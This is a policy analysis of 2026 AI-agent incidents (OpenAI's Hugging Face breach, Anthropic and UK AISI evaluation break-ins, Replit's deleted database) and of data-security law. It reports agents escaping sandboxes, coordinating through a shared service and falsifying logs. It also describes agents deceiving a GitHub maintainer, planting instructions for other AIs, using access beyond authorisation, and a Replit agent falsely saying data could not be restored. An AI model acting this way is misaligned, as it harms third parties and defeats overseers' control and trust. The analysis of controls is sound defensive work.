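The sandbox is the clearest example of a control that OpenAI had in place and its agents defeated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had tested and validated the sandbox. On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes. OpenAI would have complied at the time with a rule that required only a sandbox.

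Separation between the agents was much weaker. ExploitGym was supposed to measure each agent alone, but the package service made one agent's discoveries available to hundreds of others. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. Giving each run a separate copy of the service would have cost more but would have removed the main channel between the agents.

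The package service supplied software, provided a route to the internet and stored files that every agent could read, so several protections depended on it. Suppose, for illustration, a system has three barriers and each fails one time in ten. An attacker gets past all three one time in 1,000 if they fail independently, but one time in ten if they all depend on the same service. An organisation could therefore install every control on a list and still have very little defence in depth.

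On 19 July, agents also took over a machine inside OpenAI, using a recent but publicly known flaw in Linux, the machine's operating system. This played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. A rule with a deadline for installing security fixes might have prevented it, but OpenAI does not say how long a fix had been available, so it is unclear whether the company would have missed a reasonable deadline.

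### Alerts and the decision not to stop

OpenAI's conventional monitoring raised alarms on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but did not reveal the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misconduct. The company used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged the monitoring inadequate.

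A much cruder alarm, one that counted new entries per hour, might have been enough. By 20 July, the part of the package service that held the main message board contained about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million of them belonged to messages and files that agents had sent each other, and METR's first inspection suggested that legitimate use accounted for less than 5% of the rest. The outage on 4 July had already shown that heavy traffic was a warning sign.

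The reliability of the logs is in some dispute. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the agent transcripts it examined, but OpenAI says no attempt it observed altered the logs its monitors ultimately see.

Better alerts would not have helped if nobody acted on them. On 27 June, the responders could see that agents were communicating when they shouldn't and moving through the network. They had some excuse, because scanning a network is not obviously alarming during a test of hacking skill. But agents that are supposed to work alone inside a sandbox should not use a shared service to get out of it, whatever the test is measuring.

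The July decision to restart seems worse in hindsight, because OpenAI knew by then that agents had taken over a service outside their sandboxes. It fixed the flaw the agents had used but did not recognise that their behaviour was itself a problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first saw the Hugging Face incident primarily as a security issue. An internal team had learned of the message board in May, and responders had learned of it in June, but the leaders of the July response did not know it existed.

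OpenAI also lacked a quick way to stop a test across its systems. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03, but responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. The usual rules on permissions, networks, logs and access reviews do not require an organisation to stop an agent that has escaped. The halting clause would probably have done more good than any other in the table, and it is among the cheapest to implement.

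### Were the basics enough?

EFF's answer became firmer over the autumn. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues had written only about what better practice could have done. By November, McKinney and Python argued that the year's incidents probably would not have happened if the companies had followed basic security protocols. They also complained that developers had discovered most of the incidents long after they happened.

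OpenAI agrees that security fundamentals, including least privilege, isolation and strong authentication, are "as vital as ever". It adds that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust", because its agents found previously unknown flaws and combined them. It wants several independent controls for each purpose and expects agents to attack the controls themselves.

OpenAI has an interest in presenting the breach as the work of unusually capable software, and EFF has an interest in showing that existing security practice is a good enough basis for law. Their accounts overlap more than those interests suggest. Independent layers of defence are an old recommendation, and little in OpenAI's list of lessons would have surprised a security engineer ten years ago. The two organisations disagree mainly about how much a minimum standard can achieve against an attacker this capable.

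OpenAI would have passed much of a security inspection on 7 July, but agents were on the internet within about a day. By 7 July, the company had removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the known flaw, rebuilt the affected service and told the supplier. It also had sandboxes, outbound network controls and a monitoring tool that had recently raised alarms.

A better checklist would have included where the package service could connect, who was watching the tests and why the agents had attacked the service. These are basic questions, but an inspector needs to understand the system to ask them. The case therefore gives limited support to a prescriptive rule, which specifies the controls to install, and rather more to an outcome-based rule, which might require that no single compromised service gives a test agent internet access.

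Ordinary controls alone probably could not have guaranteed that the agents stayed in their sandboxes, but they could very likely have prevented the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI had about six weeks after the first sighting, and two weeks after the June alert, to stop the tests and close the exit. EFF's claim is convincing if "basic practice" includes acting on warnings, but much less so if it means only installing standard products and keeping them up to date.

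### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI first blocked ExploitGym entirely and removed the package service from the research environment where the agents ran. By 25 July it had stopped all use and further training of the prototype and models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

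The permanent changes, some still in progress in August, cover most of the table above. High-risk code must run in stronger sandboxes based on virtual machines, with separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster. Outbound traffic may go only to approved destinations, and OpenAI is closing the indirect routes through shared services. It is also adding alarms for unusual traffic volumes and using its own models to look for weaknesses in the defences.

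OpenAI also set a written rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would presumably have stopped the June run if the alert had counted as severe enough. The company is building tools to halt tests by type of agent or task, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

OpenAI's biggest investment is in monitoring its models' reasoning. It now requires this monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model can use tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its stronger Astra models, it requires monitoring whenever they are used with tools. OpenAI thus applies baseline rules to its whole research environment and requires extra monitoring for more capable models. A legislature would create the same arrangement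 by adding baseline rules to a capability-threshold law.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, if it had been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No outsider has tested this estimate. OpenAI also says it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, the estimate shows how well it recognises an incident OpenAI had already studied, which is easier than recognising a new one.

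Even an accurate early warning would have helped only if it led to an adequate response, as the June alert showed. This kind of monitoring also works only while models write out their plans in a form the monitor can interpret. The agents in July often stated their plans openly in their reasoning, but lawmakers could not assume that every future model would do so. Such monitoring is also not one of the longstanding practices that EFF has in mind. Few organisations that deploy agents could build such a system, and OpenAI describes its own security work as causing significant cost and delay.

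### What the outside investigators could examine

METR investigated with Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned on two days, but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

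The investigators studied how the agents behaved from 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI defined, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. That period excluded the May warnings and the attack on OpenAI's own systems up to 19 July. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards that failed to contain the agents, the extent of the security compromise, the quality of OpenAI's investigation and its planned remedies.

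The investigators could not run the prototype, to which OpenAI had restricted access, or search the company's systems directly. They had to request data, though OpenAI supplied a great deal of it, including about 1,300 transcripts. Because there was so much to read, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR warns that they may have missed errors or even deception in its analysis. OpenAI could redact anything non-public, but METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the report.

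METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist the company's lawyers. So the account of which controls existed and how they failed comes mostly from the company responsible for them. Much of it is unflattering, which makes it more believable, but a regulator enforcing a baseline would need better access than METR had. In late August the Alabama attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios.

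### Rules that begin at release or with a customer

OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, and only a small number of its employees used it, so a duty that begins at release would never have applied. A rule limited to customer deployments would not have covered it either, because no customer was involved. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors. Constantin noted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the European rules may not cover the prototype either.

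OpenAI's own safeguards had the same gap. The company later tested how often a model would attack surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI had tested its most aggressive agents without the best protections, which it reserved for its products. Some protections have to be removed to test maximum hacking ability, but their absence made strong containment more important.

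A baseline would therefore have to apply whenever an organisation runs a model with tools, whether for a customer, for a test or during training. Training matters because the first message board appeared in training runs, weeks before the ExploitGym run that set off the June alert. A definition of "deployer" that covered only companies serving the public would exclude all of these runs.

The breach is weaker evidence for extending such rules to everyone. The threshold laws in force already covered OpenAI, so their weakness here was in the duties they imposed rather than their scope. A law that imposed the clauses in the table on only a handful of frontier developers would have done as much to contain these agents as one that also covered the invoice firm.

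Rules with a wider scope might have helped at Hugging Face. Agents found 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset on the platform, and a server for processing datasets held credentials that led to much more sensitive systems. The company's servers refused at least one agent's attempts to reach further, but tighter permissions might well have confined the agents to fewer machines. Hugging Face probably falls below every threshold in the AI laws, and its users' leaked credentials would have been just as dangerous if neither they nor Hugging Face had ever run an agent.

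## Agents with more access than their task needed: Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Replit

OpenAI's agents had to escape a sandbox before they could reach Hugging Face. In several other incidents in 2025 and 2026, the agent already had the connection or password it used. These incidents are probably a better guide to what a security baseline could do for ordinary organisations, which are more likely to give an agent too much access by mistake than to run one that can find zero-days.

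In all of these incidents, an agent had more access than authority: its credentials and network connection let it do things that nobody entitled to decide had permitted. A cleaner with a master key is in a similar position, able to open every office in a building but allowed to enter only some of them. Least privilege means limiting access, as far as possible, to what is authorised. Where access still exceeds authority, only the agent's own judgement prevents an unauthorised act, and an agent can "mistake ability for permission", as Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* puts it.

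### Simulations with a live internet connection

Anthropic began searching its old test records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations over six runs. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

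The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a piece of hidden data. An outside company, Irregular, had built them. The instructions stated that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the machines were connected to the internet. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the data.

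In one exercise, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real website and attacked it in four runs. It used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, to extract credentials and get into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document in the exercise that told a made-up company's programmers to install a package that didn't exist, so it set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. After failing to find money for a phone number, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner,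 and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get into the company's database.

A third model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real. In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Giving the agent a simple way to abort might have prevented that incident.

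Egress control would have prevented all four incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic said it believed none of them would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This is easy to believe, since none of the models had to defeat a barrier to get online. The approved list for such an exercise would also need only one outside connection, to the model itself.

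A rule that only required isolation might not have helped, because both companies thought they already had it. Either could have signed a statement of compliance in good faith. A useful rule would require someone to test the isolation before each exercise, for example by trying to load a public web page from every machine the agent can use.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security programme that began in April. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems. But the programme overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. Irregular's role here was to test models, so a law that covers only companies that train very large models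 would presumably not apply to it, whereas a security baseline for everyone who runs agents would.

Anthropic now asks outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards to meet conditions that are almost a draft of such a rule. The model has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. The tester also has the model try to escape under close supervision, confirms that the exercise has a solution, and monitors it live. The tester must tell the model which targets and actions are in scope, and must phrase limits as orders. If the network is misconfigured, the statement "you do not have internet access" becomes false and may encourage the model to treat real systems as simulated, while the order "You should not access the internet" remains useful.

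### How much was the models' fault?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but by September it had changed its mind. Its first account had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers then restarted the runs from various points, altered the evidence given to the model and checked whether its actions changed.

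Stronger signs that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

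Opus 4.7 is therefore the clearest case of an agent assuming that access meant permission, and a sentence or two defining the scope might well have stopped it. The same instruction would have been a weaker safeguard with Mythos 5. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Even the lower rate is too high to do without a network block, though Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside the simulation.

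The experiments also bear on what kind of monitoring a law should require. Anthropic tested several of its newer monitors on the records of the incidents. Those that examined the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because that reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. An alarm on the network connection could not make this mistake. If a test is supposed to be sealed, any traffic to a public address is a reason to stop it, regardless of the model's reasoning.

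Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic itself. METR has agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks. It will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. These terms are considerably better than those METR had at OpenAI.

Better containment and better models are both reasonable responses, since either isolation or a model that stopped when it encountered a real system would have prevented the harm. For a legislature, isolation has the advantage of being easier to verify. An inspector can check it in an afternoon, while Anthropic's own testing before release did not reveal misalignment this severe.

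### Government websites and a false murder tip

Anthropic disclosed further cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

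Not all of these cases involved missing restrictions. Claude worked around a paywall and a limit in a web tool, but both restrictions were weak. A short link hides the address it leads to, so a filter that checks only the address an agent requests can miss where the request ends up. A better filter also checks the final destination.

Claude did not have to get past any barrier to submit the false police tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. On 18 July, one of the pages was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October,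 81 days later.

This incident is good evidence that access can matter more than capability. Haiku 4.5 belongs to Anthropic's smallest class of models, and almost any model that can fill in a web form could have done the same. A capability threshold would probably not have singled out Haiku 4.5.

Read-only browsing would probably have prevented it. Web browsers normally use one type of request to load a page and another to submit a form, so a filter between the agent and the internet can allow the first and refuse the second. Some sites make changes when a visitor follows a link, which the filter would miss, but it would block most form submissions. Giving the agent saved copies of web pages would have been safer still.

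The rest depended on the judgement of the people involved and of the model. Someone at Anthropic designed a task that told the model to act on random live websites, and a reviewer might have asked what would happen on a site for emergency calls or crime reports. A better-behaved model would have left the murder form alone, even though its task and access allowed it to proceed.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This blunt form of egress control should work, but it makes the tests less realistic, because customers will use these agents on the real web and a saved copy of a website doesn't respond as the real one does. A permanent rule would need a way to allow some tests on the live web.

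### The UK AI Security Institute's open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced models. In its July 2026 incident, the agents had open internet access because AISI had deliberately given it to them, not because anyone had misconfigured the network.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* confirms that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during a hacking exercise. The institute ran the exercise 122 times across seven models, and the actions occurred in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the Mythos 5 cases in nine of that model's 43 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent.

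That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people, and tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. Another agent left public notes offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

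The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI concedes that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

AISI had two reasons for opening the connection, and whether it could have granted less access depends on the reason. One was to let agents download tools, which required far less than the open internet. A list of approved download sites would have blocked the anonymity network Tor and the file-transfer service that the agent used.

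GitHub is a harder case because it is both a major source of tools and the site where the agent carried out its attack. A list that allowed all of GitHub would not have prevented the most serious incident. AISI could have allowed downloads while blocking sign-ins, new accounts and proposed code changes, but a network filter can tell these apart only if it can decrypt the traffic. Alternatively, staff could have copied the tools into local storage beforehand. This can also fail if the storage is connected to the internet, as OpenAI's package service shows, so a fixed set of files would be safer than a service that fetches new ones on request.

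All four main behaviours in AISI's account seem to have required the agent to send something out. A rule that let agents receive files but not post, upload or message would therefore have prevented most of the trouble without affecting the supply of tools.

AISI also gave the agent open internet access to make the test realistic. A capable human attacker can use the whole internet and deceive people on it, and an agent without that access may look less dangerous than it is. Restricting the agent to any list of approved sites would have reduced what the test could measure. To limit the risk while keeping the test realistic, AISI would have to simulate the people and websites, or supervise the live connection closely enough to stop a run within minutes. It now plans finer network controls for these exercises and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

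AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except hacking tests, where the agents were trying to break into systems and the developers' safeguards were off. The institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

Access reviews are meant to catch outdated decisions like this one. But the case also weakens the claim that a baseline can be set without considering capability. The permission had not changed since AISI granted it. It became more dangerous because the models using it had improved, so reviews held only on a fixed schedule could have come too late. A good rule would require a new review whenever an organisation gives existing permissions to a more capable model.

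Flaws in the exercise also contributed. In a number of runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task's intended scope. AISI had also not told the agents to refrain from using the internet against real people, because it had not thought such instructions necessary. Correcting both flaws would probably have reduced incidents, but in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly.

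Later experiments suggest that a clearer understanding of the consequences wouldn't have been enough either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model through simulated versions of the test. It often attacked even when, asked directly about the same situation, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

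AISI is part of a government department and is neither a developer nor a company with customers. The threshold laws would not apply to it, and a baseline would apply only if its drafters chose to cover public bodies.

### Seven months or three days

The time it took to discover these incidents varied enormously.

| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation found it | How it came to light |
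|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic was gathering records for METR |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the research model | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI's hacking exercise | 25 to 28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | An alarm flagged data leaving through Tor |

AISI's alarm was part of its general security monitoring and unrelated to the exercise. The team still began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. The detection was partly lucky, because the agent used Tor, which looks suspicious on almost any network. The same alarm might not have gone off if the agent had used only ordinary web traffic.

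Anthropic had records of its incidents all along, but before July it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests. Its first search in July used an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts, including the January case. The second search covered about 481 million transcripts. A filter picked out the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. No human team could read that many transcripts, so a law that requires logs should also require automatic alarms.

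The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so live monitoring could have limited the damage even if it had taken an hour or two to raise the alarm. Anthropic could not count on the victims to notice the intrusions, since the two organisations it had reached by the end of July had not detected them.

### Replit and the deleted database

The incidents described above all happened at organisations that build or test advanced AI. Replit sells a coding agent that writes and runs software for its customers, many of whom are not programmers. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an application. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to make changes without his permission, but it deleted his live production database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin described the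 episode on X, where Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and apologised.

Lemkin had clearly refused the agent permission, but he had done so in a chat, and the agent's credentials still worked on the live database. Models usually follow such instructions, but nothing in Replit's system enforced this one.

Software developers normally work on a separate copy of the database and keep the credentials for the live one elsewhere. If the two had been separated here, the agent could have deleted only test data. Masad announced that Replit would separate them automatically and was working on a mode in which customers could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

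A backup limited the harm. The agent told Lemkin, the customer, that it could not restore the data, but he tried the restore function anyway and it worked. The agent's false statement was a fault in the model's behaviour. Least privilege matters for backups too, because a backup is reliable only if the agent cannot delete it.

Separate databases would still leave some need for judgement. When a new version of the application goes live, it may change how the live database stores its data. If the agent writes that change and a customer who can't read code approves it, the approval provides little protection. A warning in plain language that the change will delete 1,200 records would help more than another confirmation button.

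The Replit incident is a single case, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. It still matters because it occurred in ordinary use, when Lemkin had only asked for help with an application. The laboratory incidents are uncertain evidence about ordinary use, because Anthropic and AISI had switched off safeguards that customers get and had told the models to attack something. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely to arise where nobody has asked for a cyberattack, and that its commercial safeguards would have added protection.

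Lemkin's case also suggests that a legal duty to separate databases should fall on platforms like Replit rather than on their customers. A rule addressed to deployers might have made Lemkin responsible, because he was running the agent for his own purposes. But Replit was in a much better position to separate the databases, because it could change the default for every customer at once, including the many who would never have known to ask for a second database.

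## Personal data: an open duty in Europe and a list of controls in New York

Laws on personal data have long required organisations to secure their systems, regardless of how capable their software is. If a European company had owned the database that Replit's agent deleted, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would have applied, because the records described named executives. Its Article 32 requires security measures "appropriate" to the risk and lets the organisation choose them. New York's financial regulator instead lists the controls it requires in 23 NYCRR Part 500. The US rule on health data mixes the two approaches, and a proposal from late 2024 would bring it much closer to a list.

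### How a regulator decides what was appropriate

Article 32 binds organisations of any size that handle personal data, including contractors that handle it for others. When choosing security measures, an organisation must weigh the state of the art, the cost of each measure, the kind of data it holds and the risk to the people concerned. Breaches can bring fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These limits double if the regulator also finds a breach of the GDPR's general principle of security. The United Kingdom kept nearly the same text when it left the EU.

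The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), publishes its reasoning when it fines a company, and its decision on Capita, an outsourcing company that administers more than 600 pension schemes, is especially detailed. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file at 07:52 on 22 March 2023, and security software raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes. A little over four hours later, the attacker was using a domain administrator account, which can control the computers and users in a whole section of a network. Nobody isolated the employee's computer until 58 hours after the alert. On 29 and 30 March the attacker copied data on 6.6 million people, and on 31 March released ransomware, software that locks files so the attacker can demand payment.

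The ICO started from guidance published by others to judge whether Capita's security had been appropriate. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had recommended since February 2018 that companies divide administrator accounts into tiers, so that one stolen password doesn't open the whole network. Capita had neither tiers nor privileged access management, which grants administrator powers for a limited time and monitors their use. The ICO then considered what Capita knew. Testers Capita had asked to attack parts of its network had reported the weakness at least three times in the previous eight months.

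The ICO accepted that the missing controls were complex and potentially expensive in a network as large as Capita's, but it expected more from a company with £2.4 billion in annual revenue than from a small one. Capita had also set up a basic form of tiering while recovering from the attack, which suggested that it could have done so earlier.

The ICO judged Capita's slow response against the company's own target of answering 95% of such alerts within an hour. Capita had answered fewer than 30% of them that quickly since November 2022. The company objected that an internal target was not a legal obligation. The ICO replied that it could consider how well a company carried out its own measures, and it found that 16 comparable security services took just over an hour to respond on average. The outside comparison is important because a regulator that relied only on internal targets would reward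 companies for setting easy ones.

The open duty is therefore more specific than its wording suggests, because the ICO interpreted "appropriate" using lists that existed before the attack. Capita could have read them all, but it couldn't have known which items the ICO would later treat as essential. It complained that the law was uncertain, even while admitting that its security had fallen short.

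### Four attacks and what was missing

The ICO's decisions on British Airways, the construction group Interserve and the software company Advanced show the same method at work on different failures.

| Company and year of attack | Main failings | From entry to discovery | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways, 2018 | No second login check on remote access; an administrator's password in plain text | 75 days | £20 million (£183 million proposed) |
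| Interserve, 2020 | No follow-up of a malware alert; outdated software; weak training | About a month | £4.4 million |
| Advanced, 2022 | No second login check on some products; no regular scanning; haphazard updates | About 30 hours | £3.1 million (£6.1 million proposed) |
| Capita, 2023 | No tiers or time limits for administrators; slow response to alerts | Alert within minutes, action after 58 hours | £14 million (£45 million proposed) |

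The login check missing at British Airways and Advanced was multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a physical token, as well as a password. The ICO's 2020 penalty notice against British Airways describes an attacker who logged in with the credentials of a supplier's employee and later changed the airline's website so that it copied customers' card details. An outsider noticed and told the company. Egress control on the airline's servers would not have blocked this copying, because the details went from customers' browsers to the attacker's site.

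The ICO's *Monetary Penalty Notice* names ten security policies and standards that Interserve had in place at the time of the attack. On 1 April 2020, an employee working from home opened a malicious email. The home connection bypassed the company gateway that was supposed to restrict access to malicious sites. Antivirus software reported that it had removed the malware, and nobody checked whether it had. A month later the attacker took over 283 systems and 16 accounts, 12 of them privileged, and uninstalled the antivirus software. The law firm Burges Salmon lists the missed alert and the outdated software among the ICO's main findings. ITPro's *UK outsourcer Interserve fined £4.4 million for litany of data protection failings* adds that 40 servers holding personal data ran old versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported.

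Advanced shows that a company with a high compliance score can still have a serious security gap. It supplied software to health and care providers, and the products with MFA held about 95% of the personal data in that part of its business. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) against the company, the attacker entered through a product without MFA and could then reach the entire health network. Advanced had built and tested an MFA system for the remaining products more than a year earlier, but did not deploy it because it planned to replace those products and believed customers would resist it.

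The attacker at Advanced probably gained administrator access through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two years earlier. Advanced owned a scanning tool that could have found the flaw, but had not used it on the health network. The ICO took its standard for patching from Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic security that requires critical updates to be installed within 14 days. Advanced held the certificate for its corporate network but not for the health network. The attack cut off 658 customers from products they used, in some cases for more than nine months, and disrupted the NHS 111 telephone service.

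Nothing in the four decisions suggests that an attacker needed a zero-day, so a list written in advance could have named most of the missing controls. It is harder for a list to address the neglected alerts at Interserve and Capita, because both companies had the relevant tool and it worked. OpenAI's handling of its June alert was a similar failure.

The Capita case also weakens the argument for relying on access reviews. Capita reviewed its privileged accounts every quarter, yet the account the attacker took over, named "backupadmin", still had administrator rights throughout its domain. The reviews checked accounts against Capita's own security standard, so they could not correct a standard that allowed too much. The account was a service account, used by software rather than a person, which makes it the closest equivalent in these cases to an AI agent's login.

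The greatest weakness of the open duty is that regulators enforce it slowly and rarely. Each of the four fines came more than two years after the attack. Unlike power-grid regulators, who audit on a schedule, the ICO acts mostly on breaches it hears about, and it first contacted Advanced because of news reports. UK law requires a company that handles data for others to report a breach to its customers, but not to the regulator. Enforcement Tracker's *Advanced Computer Software Group Ltd* lists 28 British fines among the 3,059 in its database, and the law firm Alston & Bird calls Advanced's fine one of only a handful that the ICO has imposed for inadequate security.

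The size of a fine is also hard to predict. British Airways paid about £47 for each person affected, Interserve and Advanced about £39, and Capita about £2. These amounts need not match, because the ICO considers turnover, cooperation and many other factors besides the number of victims. But they give a company little help in deciding how much to spend on security.

The duty adapted without amendment, which a list could not have done. Legislators adopted the GDPR in 2016, but the ICO could still judge Capita by the 2018 guidance on administrator tiers. It could also apply the same article to stolen card details and to a hospital supplier's locked systems.

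### New York's list

Part 500 applies to anyone who needs a licence or similar authorisation under New York's banking, insurance or financial services laws. It took effect in March 2017, and the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) made it much stricter. Several of its clauses closely match the controls people now propose for agents.

Every covered company must limit each user's access to what the job requires, and let people use privileged accounts only for tasks that need them. It must review all access at least once a year, remove what is no longer necessary and promptly cut off anyone who leaves. Anyone who uses the company's systems must use MFA, unless the chief information security officer approves an equally secure alternative in writing. The regulation also requires audit trails. According to the New York State Bar Association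 (NYSBA), these must help the company detect and respond to harmful security events, and the company must also be able to reconstruct significant financial transactions.

By 15 April each year, the company's top executive and its security chief must sign a statement that either certifies that the company materially complied during the previous year or acknowledges that it did not. An acknowledgement must name the sections the company broke and give a timetable for repairs. The company must keep the supporting evidence for five years. This is attestation, since no outsider has to confirm the statement. The option to admit a failure is a sensible addition, because it lets a company with a known gap tell the regulator about it without lying or missing the deadline.

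Small companies get a partial exemption if they meet any one of three tests: fewer than 20 employees and contractors, less than $7.5 million in revenue in each of the last three years, or less than $15 million in assets. If the forty-person invoice firm were a licensed insurance broker with $5 million in annual revenue, it would qualify. It would still have to limit access, review that access yearly, use MFA for remote access and most privileged accounts, and submit the annual statement, but it would not need audit trails, encryption or an incident response plan. For a firm running an agent, the missing audit trail would be the worst gap, because nobody could reconstruct what the agent had done.

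The heavier tier, called Class A, covers companies with at least $20 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates' business in New York, and either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in total revenue. They must have independent audits, which their own internal auditors may carry out. They also need privileged access management, software that watches individual computers for suspicious activity, and a central system for logs and alerts. Class A is a size threshold, but unlike the thresholds in the AI laws, it adds duties to a minimum that already applies to everyone else.

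If the Class A requirements had applied to Capita, an examiner could have cited the lack of privileged access management before the attack, without having to argue about what was appropriate. But Capita already had the monitoring software and the central alerts, and Part 500 sets no time limit for answering an alert. The department would have had to rely on a more general duty to respond to security events, which is nearly as open as Article 32.

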